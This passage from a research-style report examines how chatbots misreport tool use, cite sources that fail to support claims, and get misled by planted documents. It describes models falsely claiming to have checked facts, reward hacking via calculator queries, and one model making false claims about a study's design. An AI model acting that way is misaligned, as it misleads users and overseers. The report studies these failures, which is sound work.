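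Now suppose the model adds that it confirmed the date on the harbour authority's website, and this raises the rater's belief that the date is correct from 80% to 90%. With a true date still worth 10 and a false one −10, the guess then appears to be worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8

although the date is no more likely to be right. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the plain guess beats the honest report 88% of the time, and the guess with the false claim beats it 98% of the time. Training on such votes would reinforce the claim along with the date.

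Calculator hacking is the best evidence for this explanation, since OpenAI classes it as reward hacking. The tool worked and the model could use it, so a broken tool cannot explain the behaviour. The evidence is weaker for false reports in general. None of the rating studies described earlier tested whether people prefer answers presented as checked. OpenAI says it changed grading during reinforcement learning as part of its work on Astra's alignment, which would fit this explanation. But it also changed the pretraining data, and the card does not separate the effects of the two changes on false reports.

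#### Imitation of people who did check

Models learn from text by people who had looked things up, run code or made phone calls. A forum reply that gives a date, for example, may begin with "I just checked". A model that has learned to write such replies can produce that phrase as easily as the date, even when it has checked nothing.

ChatGPT's claims of physical experience fit this explanation. Williams and colleagues found 34.5 cases per 100,000 replies in which GPT-5.4 claimed first-hand experiences, possessions or personal contacts. No tool could have given the model those experiences, but such claims are common in human writing. A false promise to keep working in the background also resembles something a colleague might say.

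This evidence is only circumstantial. Raters may also like answers that sound experienced, in which case training would strengthen a habit that began as imitation. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks where it has no tools, would help to separate these effects. If false claims of having searched or verified were already common before reinforcement learning, imitation would better explain how they began.

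#### Confusion about what the tool returned

Sethi and colleagues' results support this explanation most directly. The model reported the failure every time the tool returned an error message, and gave false reports only when it had to recognise the failure from the content. If the model simply tended to supply a value whenever one was missing, it should have invented some after error messages too.

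But the model could often recognise the failure when told to look for it. When the researchers instructed it to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and listed what counts as a failure, dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. A general instruction to verify the tool's output, without this explicit way to report failure, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model lacked an approved alternative to answering. The list of failures may also have helped, because it made clear that a redacted value is not an answer.

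Developers' prompts seem to matter for the same reason. The researchers examined nine software frameworks for building agents and found that none gave the model instructions for when a tool fails. They tested prompts from three frameworks. CrewAI's standard prompt, which demanded a final answer most strongly, had a dishonest rate of 24.67%. However, they used a slightly different procedure and a larger set of questions for this prompt, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 14.10%.

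The benchmark did not test how often the status line instruction would make a model reject a good result, such as a page that really does give 1874. Every tool result was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have looked perfect. A correct status line also does not guarantee that the rest of the answer is honest, because some responses correctly reported a failure and then gave a false reason for it.

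Confusion also cannot easily explain the last row of the ChatGPT table, which covers replies that presented a claim as true even though the model's own reasoning indicated it was untrue. This happened in 322.3 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. Reasoning text is an imperfect guide to what produced an answer, and another language model applied the labels, but in these cases the doubt at least appeared in the model's reasoning.

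The explanations call for different remedies. Sethi and colleagues suggest using software to convert a tool response that is marked successful but unusable into an explicit error before it reaches the model. This should prevent many false reports that come from confusion. It would not stop calculator hacking, because there the tool correctly returns the result of the model's query. A grader would have to read the query and compare it with the claims in the answer to remove the reward for calculator hacking.

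## How often do cited sources fail to support the answer?

If a chatbot says the Port Ellery lighthouse opened in 1874 and links to the harbour authority's page, a reader can check that page for the date. Researchers studying citation support run the same check on thousands of claims, usually with a language model doing the reading. The failure rates they report range from a few per cent to over 80%, partly because the studies count different things.

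### How a citation check works

A typical check splits an answer into single claims, as VeriScore does, but opens the source cited for each claim instead of searching for evidence. A judge, usually another language model, checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim.

Suppose a chatbot makes three claims about the lighthouse. It cites the harbour authority's page for the date and the height, and a book, *Lights of the North Coast*, for the third claim. The page gives the date but not the height, and the book does not exist.

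| Claim | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1874 | Yes | Yes |
| It is 31 metres tall | Yes | No |
| Its last keeper left in 1962 | No | No |

The cited sources fail to support two of the three claims, a rate of 67%. The lighthouse may still be 31 metres tall, because a claim can be true even if its cited source doesn't support it.

Other counting rules would give other rates for the same answer. If researchers excluded every source they could not open, they would leave out the book and report one failure in two, or 50%. If they instead checked both the cited pages and those the chatbot found but did not cite, they might find the height on one of them, which would leave only the claim about the keeper unsupported (33%). If the unit is the whole answer, one failure makes the rate 100%.

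### A benchmark built to be hard

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 opening questions for *HalluHard*: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. One legal question asks whether a court should admit testimony that a mechanic accused of assault had talked the night before about visiting his mother in a distant city.

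Each conversation has three turns. After the first and second answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. Every question outside programming comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

The judge can search up to five times for each claim and read whole web pages and PDFs. It marks a claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist, does not match its description, or does not fully support the claim. The fault can be small. In an example conversation on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, a user asks for a straightforward test of hallucination, and the model recommends SimpleQA, correctly citing the paper that introduced it. But the model adds that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

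Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge checks them for packages and functions that do not exist. An answer fails if it contains even one invented function.

The table shows the failure rates with and without web search for the two models that led the benchmark. GPT-5.2 ran in its reasoning mode.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
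| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

The average combines error rates measured per claim with a programming error rate measured per whole answer. Across the three subjects with citations, Opus 4.5's error rate fell from 71.5% to 30.6%, a larger improvement than in the average.

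With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues scored only 100 of the opening questions in each subject with citations, and up to five claims per answer, so each of those rates is based on at most 1,500 claims. The programming rates are based on 600 answers. A rough calculation that treats the claims and answers as independent suggests that chance could produce either decline, so it is safer to conclude that search made no clear difference in either case.

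Without search, a model that has to cite a little-known paper from memory will often attach a claim to a paper that does not contain it. Some of those claims will be true, so a rate of 84% does not mean that 84% of the statements were false.

### Better references, but not always better support

For research questions, Fan and colleagues distinguish claims whose cited source does not exist (reference failures) from claims that the cited source does not support. The categories overlap, because a source that does not exist cannot support anything. The last column therefore subtracts the reference failures from the overall failure rate, which leaves the claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

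| Model | Reference wrong or invented | Claim unsupported | Real source, but claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% | 47.2% → 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% | 45.4% → 22.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. For Opus 4.5, it also halved the share of claims that misdescribe a real source, but for GPT-5.2 that share changed by only one percentage point.

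Fan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 did worse partly because it cited research papers more often than Opus 4.5, which tended to cite encyclopaedic pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. A model that has seen only a title and an extract can name the right paper but fill in details it has not read. If this explanation is right, part of Opus 4.5's lead comes from citing sources that are easier for a model to open, which may not be the sources a researcher would want.

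Mistakes also persist within a conversation. In the subjects with citations, failure rates rose in later turns, when the model's input included its earlier answers. Seven models tested on research questions without search repeated between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from their first answers in later ones.

Models seem to handle questions about obscure things worse than questions about invented ones. In a separate test with 350 short questions, models often gave wrong answers about real but little-known artworks and papers, but tended to decline to answer when the artwork or paper did not exist. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure item appears in the training text just enough to prompt a guess. A question about a real lighthouse in a small harbour would probably fall into this group and benefit from a search.

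The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked whether sources supported more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other in 92.5% of cases, and the judge matched their joint verdict in 87.9%. SAFE, an older automated method that reads only the extracts a search engine shows, matched it in 81.8%. Since roughly one in eight of the judge's verdicts is open to dispute, a gap of two or three points between models means little, but a fall from 84% to 30% is far too large for such errors to explain.

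One rule in the judge's instructions may also hide failures. For legal cases, the judge must not count a claim as a hallucination if the page needed to check it returns an access error, including "not found". The rule avoids penalising a model for a temporary fault on a website, but an invented web address produces the same error.

### More correct answers, weaker links

Ordinary search users see citations most often in Google's AI Overviews. The AI company Oumi tested these summaries for the *New York Times* and found that their accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between two rounds of questions. The share of correct answers that the linked sources did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

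In the first round, about 54% of all answers were both correct and fully supported (0.85 × 0.63). In the second round, the share fell to about 40% (0.91 × 0.44). A reader who followed the links could therefore confirm fewer answers in the second round, even though more of them were correct.

A stronger model that recalls more facts could produce this pattern by writing from memory and adding citations afterwards, but we cannot tell from the figures whether that happened. Longer summaries with more claims would also be harder to support in full.

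Google objected that the study's questions came from SimpleQA, which has errors in its answer key, and that people do not search for such things. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's answers are wrong, which could account for part of the 9% of summaries that Oumi marked as inaccurate in the second round. Errors in the answer key have little bearing on the links, because they do not change what a cited page contains. The second objection is stronger, because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts and the links may well be better on the subjects that most people look up.

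The automated checker may also have inflated both percentages, because it marks a supported answer as unsupported if it misses a sentence deep in a long page or a figure in a table. If it made such errors at the same rate in both rounds, they would not explain the rise between them. But if the summaries began to link to longer or more complicated pages, the checker could have made more errors in the second round.

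### Real pages that distort the picture

*Verified Misguidance* covers more models and more everyday questions. The researchers took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and put them to ten models from five companies, with no instructions about how to cite. They then opened the cited pages and had a language model assess 761,495 citations. The assessment looked for three faults:

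- In 30.6% of citations, the citing sentence misrepresented the page or had no basis in it.
- In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question.
- In 5.1%, the purpose of the page clashed with what the user wanted, as when a model cites a promotional page for a plain factual question.

The second figure comes from a fixed table that scores six types of publisher in ten subject areas, so it measures how risky a type of source is, not whether the page is right. A careful blog post by a doctor would fail on a medical question, and a government page would pass even if it were wrong. By this measure, failures nearly doubled in areas such as medicine, law and finance, where a bad source can do the most harm.

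Checking only for support would miss many of the unsuitable sources. In 19.8% of citations, an unsuitable source was the only fault. The sentence reported the page faithfully, and the page served the right purpose.

Models that chose suitable sources more often also tended to misrepresent them more often. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented 42.3% of its sources. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources for 30.1% of its citations and misrepresented 12.3% of its sources. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 differed in a similar way on research questions. An official report is a better authority than a blog, but it may also be longer, more heavily qualified and easier to misrepresent.

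*Verified Misguidance* attributes most of these differences to the companies' search systems, because the company that made a model accounts for 88–96% of the variation in each measure. That inference is only partly secure, because there are just five companies and two models from the same company usually share much of their training as well as a search system. The model itself can also matter a good deal. The reasoning version of one Perplexity model misrepresented 18.0% of its sources and the ordinary version 34.1%, although their rates of unsuitable sources differed by less than two percentage points.

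There is independent evidence, however, that the search system affects which sources a chatbot uses. Amani and colleagues studied 171,264 conversations donated by users of four chatbots. They found that Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sites in the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but that neither site appeared in Claude's results. A model can hardly cite a page that its search system never returns, or avoid poor pages if most of its results are poor.

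Two chatbots can also give the same answer but cite sources of very different quality. All ten models in *Verified Misguidance* gave the same answer to a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately every time, while Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs and misrepresented them in 80–100% of citations.

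Depending on the model, 2.1% to 15.5% of citations linked to pages that were no longer accessible. One model cited a major US climate assessment, an excellent source, at a government web address that had closed months earlier, so a reader could not have used the link to check the claim.

The researchers could retrieve the pages for only 63.2% of citations, mostly because forums block automated visitors, so they describe their failure rates as lower bounds. This is reasonable for suitability, since forums tend to score badly, but less so for fidelity, because a model may summarise a forum post accurately.

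Depending on the model, 71.3–96.1% of answers in the study contained at least one citation with one of the three faults. This percentage rises with the number of citations per answer. An answer with eleven good sources and one weak blog counts the same as an answer whose only source is invented, so the percentage is a poor measure of how often users are misled.

### Support in the wrong place

A model may cite a source that doesn't support its claim even when it had evidence for the claim. Amani and colleagues looked for each claim's support first in the citation right after it, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in the pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite.

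The adjacent citation supported only 30–46% of claims. Another 14–53%, across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, were supported by pages that the answer never cited, so readers could not use the answer to find the evidence.

ChatGPT's claims were about equally accurate whether only an uncited page supported them (3.33 out of 5 for factuality) or the support was in a citation elsewhere in the answer (3.35). Claims that matched nothing the search had returned scored clearly lower. A study that checks each claim only against the page cited beside it would count all three groups as failures, although only the last group stands out as less reliable.

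Wholly invented web addresses were rare, at 1–2% of citations. With search on, 7% of the references Opus 4.5 gave for research questions were still bad, but the two figures are not comparable. Those questions were much harder, and a reference counted as bad if any detail the model gave about the source was wrong.

### When the page itself is wrong

If the tourist board's page gives the year as 1847 when the true year is 1874, a chatbot that repeats the error and cites the page will pass every check of citation support. Two papers from July 2026 measured how search agents respond to planted bad pages.

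*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested deep research agents, which search many times and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion and generated documents supporting it. The documents imitated research papers, news stories, blogs or social media posts, and were attributed to institutions of high, medium or low standing. The researchers inserted these documents into the agents' search results without publishing anything on the web.

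Researchers tested two open-source agents, each with three different language models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own, not if it just quoted or refuted it. A single planted document raised the average share of misled reports from 0% to 54.7%.

The 0% is unsurprising, because an agent is unlikely to reach an invented conclusion unaided. The 54.7% comes from a demanding test, because the planted document looked like a paper from a respected institution except when the researchers were varying those features. The figure measures how often agents believed the conclusion after seeing the document. The study does not measure how often a real search turns up a comparable document, so the figure is not an estimate of how many real reports are false.

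The document's position in the search results made almost no difference. On average, it misled open-source agents 66.2% of the time when it was near the top and 64.5% when it was near the bottom. Adding more documents also had little effect. Timing mattered more: agents adopted the document's conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw it before their research and 44.2% when they saw it during their research. The rate rose sharply when they saw it just before writing, when they had little opportunity to find contrary evidence.

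The agents could have caught the falsehoods. Zhu and colleagues kept a planted document only if five language models with search access all judged it misleading, and those five included all three models that ran the open-source agents. A model could therefore rely on a document when writing a report even though it had rejected the same document when asked to verify it.

The researchers therefore tried two remedies. One added an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until other evidence confirmed it. The other had a second agent check each claim in the finished report by searching the same pages, including the planted documents. Both lowered the share of misled reports, but even together they did not bring it to zero.

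### Do agents notice a bad source?

In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a separate language model that wrote one document each time an agent searched. They controlled how often these documents looked trustworthy, were relevant and were factually correct, varying one of the three at a time. They tested 12 systems on 200 questions from each of two test sets.

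Several openly available agents answered confidently even when the documents came from sites on a list of fake and misleading news outlets and carried obvious warning signs. The documents in this condition were otherwise relevant and correct, so the confident answers may well have been right. The finding shows that these agents disregarded warning signs more than it shows that they gave false answers, but disregarding them would do harm if a page's content were as poor as its source.

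When every document was factually wrong, the models still answered many of the easier questions correctly because they had already learned the answers. A model's memory can thus protect a user from a bad page, but only for familiar facts. The harder test set uses questions that the models could not answer without documents, so a model would have nothing in memory to contradict a false page about them.

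The study scores abstention according to how good the evidence was. Let ρ be the product of the shares of trustworthy, relevant and correct documents. The score is then

- 1 for a right answer,
- 1 − ρ for saying "I don't know" or running out of searches,
- 0 for a wrong answer.

If half the documents are false and the other conditions are perfect, ρ is 0.5 and abstaining scores 0.5. If all the documents are false, abstaining scores as much as a right answer. AA-Omniscience, by contrast, always gives abstentions zero. Scoring abstentions by ρ suits a search agent because the agent gets no credit for declining when good evidence is available. But an agent that ignores its documents and answers correctly from memory still gets full marks, so a high score doesn't show that the agent checked them.

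### Which errors does search remove?

Search is most effective at preventing invented references, and it can supply facts that a model never retained. It is less reliable at making a model report a source accurately, as GPT-5.2's results on research questions show. It also introduces errors that the model would not have made from memory, when a page it retrieves is false or not authoritative enough for the question.

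The studies differ too much in their questions, units and standards of support to give one overall rate for these errors. A hypothetical example shows how search can change the mix of errors. Suppose a model answering from memory gets 700 of 1,000 obscure dates right. With search, it finds a page for each date, but 50 of the pages are wrong and the model accurately repeats what they say. It also misreports 95 of the 950 correct pages.

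| | Right | Wrong, and no page supports it | Wrong, and the cited page supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| With search | 855 | 95 | 50 |
| With search and a perfect citation check | 855 | 0 | 50 |

Search halves the number of errors here, and a citation check that rejects every unsupported date removes most of the rest. The remaining 50 errors make up 5.5% of the answers that pass the check. They are the hardest for a user to catch, because anyone who opens the link will find the false date on the page.

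For well-known facts, searching can make answers less accurate. If the model's memory were right 990 times in 1,000, the same search would lower that to 855 unless the model compared each page with what it had learned in training. For an obscure lighthouse, it has learned nothing it could compare with the tourist board's page.

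## How can a test show that an answer depends on its sources?

Suppose a chatbot says that the Port Ellery lighthouse opened in 1874 and cites the harbour authority's page, which gives that date. The citation passes any check of whether the page supports the claim, including HalluHard's, even if the model recalled the date and added the page afterwards. To test whether the answer depends on the page, researchers change what the model can read and see whether its answer changes.

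### Planting a statement in the wrong document

In 2024, Wallat and colleagues ran an early experiment on after-the-fact citation. They used Command R+, which Cohere trained specifically to ground its answers in documents. The model received real questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and cited passages for short statements in its answers. The researchers then added one of these statements to a different document and asked the question again. Most statements were a few words long, such as "Emperor penguin", so the altered document contained the words but no real evidence for the claim.

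When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document in 57% of cases if the document was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had cited it for something else, and 12% if it was a random document.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are added after the fact, but their figures come from documents they had altered to attract a citation, so the percentages do not give a rate for ordinary answers. The results suggest that the model attached citations partly by matching words, though the statements may still have come from other passages the model had read. The study covered only one model, and Wallat and colleagues call their analysis limited.

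*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the test with controls and compares search agents trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, to see whether training makes their citations more faithful. On four sets of questions, the rate of after-the-fact citation changed by between −1.2 and +4.3 percentage points for Search-R1, and by between −1.6 and +0.8 for ReSearch. All of the 95% intervals included zero, though some were too wide to rule out a modest improvement. The lack of a clear effect is unsurprising, because neither agent's reward depended on whether the cited passage had produced the claim.

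### Could the model have answered without a source?

The simplest control is to ask the same questions with search switched off. If the model answers 1874 without search, a correct answer with search does not show that it used the page.

Rousseau and colleagues used this control to confirm that all 12 systems could answer some of the easier questions, which come from HotpotQA, from memory. GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, answered 60% of these correctly even when every document it received was false. The researchers conclude that anyone using HotpotQA to evaluate search agents should first test the agents without search.

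This control shows only whether a model can recall the date without tools. A model that can recall it may still have read it on the page. Failing to recall the date doesn't prove that the page supplied it, either. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often recall a stored fact only after reasoning, so the page might have reminded the model of a date it had already stored.

Questions about events after the model's training, or about invented records like those Sethi and colleagues used, largely remove this problem because the model has no memory of the answer. A correct answer must then come from the retrieved text or from a guess. But such questions can't show whether the model uses the text when it also remembers an answer. A model may rely on the retrieved page for last week's election result, yet ignore it for a lighthouse's opening date that it learned in training.

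### Taking the source away

If an answer depends on a document, removing the document should change the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this idea to agents that search several times. It deletes one of the ten documents returned by a search and replays the agent from that point, with all earlier steps unchanged. It repeats this for every document from every search, so an agent that searches four times needs 40 replays per question. The study reports that how useful a document is judged to be on its own does not predict how much it contributes to the agent's later work.

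If the answer changes when a document is removed, the document probably mattered, provided the agent gives a stable answer when the document is present. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have learned the answer in training, found it in another document, or searched again and reached the same page. OpenAI's broken-search-tool test removes every source at once, but it measures whether the model reports the failure.

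### Changing what the source says

An altered copy of the source can distinguish reading from recall more clearly than a missing one. *Cited but Unused* (2026) uses the following procedure:

1. Find a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, such as 1874.
2. Replace it throughout the passages and their titles with a false value, such as 1892.
3. Have the model answer again.
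4. If it now gives 1892, count the answer as coming from the passages. If it still gives 1874, count it as coming from memory. If it gives both or neither, discard the case.

The procedure leaves out questions that already contain the value, since the model could copy it from the question. If the altered passage gives the date as 1892 and the model answers 1892, that is strong evidence that the answer depends on the passage, because the model is unlikely to produce that date otherwise.

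An answer of 1874 is weaker evidence of memory, because the true date may remain in the lighthouse page's web address, a photo caption or the search engine's excerpt. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes similar leaks in a test that altered biological data. One agent read a file name stored inside a compressed file and discovered that the researchers had swapped some data. Some files also contained summaries calculated from the original data. The researchers therefore processed every version, including the original, with the same software, so that the versions differed only in the evidence.

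Live searches cause another problem, because an agent may search differently the second time. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how the presentation of documents affects citations, avoids this with a frozen replay, which restores the recorded conversation with all its search results, blocks live search and changes one part of the record. Before the model runs, software compares the new record with the original and stops if anything else has changed. All 452 trials, which used GPT-5.4, passed this check.

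A frozen replay makes the cause of a change easier to identify, but it prevents the agent from investigating further. For example, after reading the date 1892, a careful agent might have opened the harbour board's records to check it.

### Why flagging a conflict can be better than obeying the source

The altered page is deliberately false, so a model that repeats 1892 gives a wrong answer. If developers rewarded models only for following altered sources, they would train them to believe planted documents like those in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. It would be better for the model to answer that the page gives 1892 but it recalls 1874, and that the user should check another source. That answer would also show that the model had read the page and compared it with what it knew.

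*Cited but Unused* would discard that answer because it contains both dates. This is reasonable for sorting answers by whether they came from memory or from the page, but it leaves out some of the most careful answers. An evaluation of checking should count these answers separately.

Keeping the recalled date is not always a fault either. Under Wallat and colleagues' conditions for a faithful citation, when a cited document changes, the model may change its answer, use other evidence or rely on memory. It can therefore keep 1874 if it stops citing the altered page for that date. If it still cites the page, the citation is false, because the page now says 1892.

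The right response also depends on the request. If someone asks what date the page gives, the answer should be 1892, with or without a warning, but someone who asks when the lighthouse opened needs to know about the conflict.

### Questions that no source answers

A test can also give the model sources that do not contain the answer. For example, a page might describe a lighthouse's height and colour but not its opening date. If the model gives an opening year and cites the page, the year cannot have come from that page.

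Rousseau and colleagues gave search agents only irrelevant documents. Search-R1's share of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%, while the GPT systems more often abstained or kept searching until they reached their limit. Another agent, SpiqaDR, abstained on 38.0% of questions when the documents were irrelevant but on only 15.2% when they were relevant but false. Agents may therefore be better at detecting irrelevant documents than false ones.

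*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) reports a related test based on a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive numbers its documents and its page scans separately. In some questions, the user needed a scan number but the tool's output contained only a document number. Even when the output labelled it as a document number, only 7 of 120 answers said that no scan number was present. Many presented the document number as a scan number, which would lead the user to the wrong item.

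In these cases the model read the output but misinterpreted it, so an unsupported answer does not prove that the model relied on memory. The test also needs similar questions that the source does answer, to catch a model that always abstains.

### Which passage changed the output?

Passage attribution gives each part of the source a score for its influence on the answer. ContextCite, a method from 2024, removes different random sets of sentences from the model's input and measures how the probability of the original answer changes. It then fits a simple formula:

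log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here xᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight wᵢ estimates how much that sentence raises the log-odds of the answer, and b is the estimated log-odds with all the sentences removed.

Removing sentences in groups helps when two pages contain the same fact. Suppose the model answers 1874 with a probability of 95% when it has both pages, 94% when it has only one, and 40% when it has neither. Removing one page at a time would make both look unimportant. Removing both lowers the probability by 55 percentage points, so the answer depends on them together. The remaining 40% suggests that memory contributes too.

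The simple formula can still mislead, because it adds up separate effects even when two sentences matter only together. A passage can also score highly without supporting the answer. For example, a page that gives 1874 as the year of a storm might make the model more likely to give that date for the lighthouse.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) combines attribution with altered sources to find facts that a summary has left out. It changes one fact in the source, such as "nearly three quarters of primary schools", keeps the summary fixed, and measures how much the probability that a language model assigns to the summary changes. The change should be larger if the summary contains the fact. The new fact must be plausible and match the old one in type and grammar, so that awkward wording alone does not affect the probability.

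A summary can match a source even if its writer never used that source, so this score measures only how well the two texts match. To investigate how a model produced an answer, researchers need to run the attribution test on that model. Such tests also need the model's probabilities, which outsiders may not be able to get for a commercial chatbot.

### What a trace can prove

A trace audit examines the record of what the model did, without rerunning it. For each cited claim, the auditor asks two questions:

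- Had the cited page entered the model's input before the model made the claim?
- Was the supporting passage in the text that the model received?

The second question matters because a search may return only a title and a short excerpt. If the opening date appears further down the page, the model could not have read it without opening the page. The auditor also needs the text as the model received it, because the live page may have changed.

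Search queries can provide further evidence. If the model's first query is "Port Ellery lighthouse 1874" and the user never mentioned that year, the model had the date before it read anything, but it could still have checked it afterwards. Amani and colleagues found that only a small share of query words in real chatbot conversations seemed to come from the model's memory, though the share rose over successive searches.

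A trace can rule out a page as the source of a claim if the page never entered the model's input in that conversation. If the page did enter the input, the trace cannot show whether the model used it or relied on memory.

Most citations pass the simplest part of this audit. The table compares the web addresses that chatbots cited in Amani and colleagues' donated conversations with the addresses that the chatbots' searches returned.

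| Chatbot | Cited addresses | Not among the search results |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 168,510 | 8,930 (5.3%) |
| Claude | 5,668 | 259 (4.6%) |
| Grok | 1,950 | 7 (0.4%) |
| DeepSeek | 7,610 | 0 |

An address outside the results can still be real, since a model may have memorised the address of a well-known site. Amani and colleagues attribute these addresses to the models' memory but acknowledge that this attribution is approximate.

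*From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI agents in the Earth sciences, describes a literature review in which an agent cited 21 DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to papers. Seven had not appeared in any search result the agent saw. Some contained formatting errors typical of text recalled from training. The researchers now check every DOI in their agents' output against the sources that the agent retrieved.

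They took the case from a catalogue of 28 incidents in four of their own systems, and they warn readers not to infer rates from it. A third of the references failed in this session, which may not be typical. The case shows that a simple text comparison can catch errors that a reader might miss in a plausible list of references.

The catalogue also includes a failure that would not be visible from the answer alone. A software change broke a system's literature search, but the system recorded the crash as "no relevant documents found" and answered anyway. The researchers found 28 identical errors in the logs. They also cite an experiment in which a language model looked for planted flaws in research methods. Its accuracy was 55% when it had only the paper and 82% when it also had the logs and code.

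### From citations to receipts

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) proposes that agents provide a "receipt" for every claim. A receipt lets someone else trace the claim to specific evidence in a saved file, whereas a citation only points to a source. For the lighthouse, a receipt would identify the saved copy of the harbour authority's page and the sentence that gives 1874.

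The study tested models from six companies with 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. The folder contained either only the documents needed for the answer or those documents mixed with many irrelevant ones. Each model answered every question three times with each version of the folder and had to list the files it used as evidence.

| Model | Accuracy, needed documents only → full folder | Cost per correct answer |
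|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% → 78.9% | $0.06 → $0.37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.4% → 77.9% | $0.12 → $0.82 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% → 80.5% | $0.11 → $0.59 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% → 74.0% | $0.17 → $0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% → 67.5% | $0.18 → $1.20 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% → 74.0% | $0.40 → $0.61 |

These scores measure how well the models found and combined evidence. The study did not score the models' lists of evidence files, so it does not show whether those lists matched the files the models used. The case for receipts therefore rests partly on a single incident, in which Fable 5, while helping to write the paper, presented accurate tables but made three false claims about the study's design in the same confident tone.

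Sánchez's audit of the grading software produced the most useful result for other evaluations. The software marked "$8.4M" wrong when the answer key said "$8.4 million". Removing two defective questions left two models with a statistically clear fall in accuracy, instead of four. Another question's answer key required a detail that the question didn't ask for. Only three of the six models happened to include it, so the mistake made them look better than the others.

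Sánchez reviewed the sampled answers himself, without seeing which model had written them. With only 41 questions and one human reviewer, the study cannot rank the models, and Sánchez does not claim that it can. An altered-source test could have similar grading errors. For example, software that searched for "1874" would group an answer that pointed out the conflict with one that ignored the page.

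### When the tool's own report is misleading

Jeffries found that the research assistant's tools sometimes described their results inaccurately, though people auditing a trace normally assume that these descriptions are accurate. In one case, 4,772 documents matched the user's search but the tool could return only 20. Its output began "Found 20 document(s)" and did not mention the rest. An agent that told the user there were 20 matching documents would have been wrong even though its answer matched its source exactly.

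To measure the effect, Jeffries wrote an incomplete and a complete description of each of 40 tool results. Three models answered questions from these descriptions. In a separate test, three models acted as verifiers and judged whether the output supported a false answer that Jeffries had written. The verifier figures cover all 40 cases, but the question-answering figures cover only 32, because Jeffries had used the other eight to refine the grading.

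| What the incomplete output left out | Agents' answers with unsupported claims, incomplete → complete | Verifiers accepting the false answer, incomplete → complete |
|---|---|---|
| The search covered only part of a document | 100% → 8% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| More documents matched than the tool listed | 62% → 0% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| A page number was only an estimate | 100% → 20% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
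| Which numbering system a number belonged to | 100% → 94% | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 |

Changing the wording of the output reversed all 90 verdicts in the first three rows. The incomplete output gave the verifiers no way to discover the error, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their mistakes. Jeffries tested this with 46 false answers that agents had actually written, and two verifiers judged each one. When asked whether an answer was correct, the verifiers accepted it in 90 of 92 judgments if they had only the tool output, and in none if they also had the missing facts. When Jeffries supplied the facts but asked only whether the answer was supported, they accepted it 56 times.

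The 90 reversals are more limited evidence than they seem, because they come from 30 false answers, all about one archive, and Jeffries chose the cases to reproduce known defects. Some of the complete descriptions also told the model how to handle the missing information, so the improvement among agents may not come from the facts alone. The preprint still shows clearly that a verifier can approve a false answer because it shares the agent's incomplete evidence. An auditor can catch such errors only by comparing the tool's output with what the tool did.

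### A test with 100 altered sources

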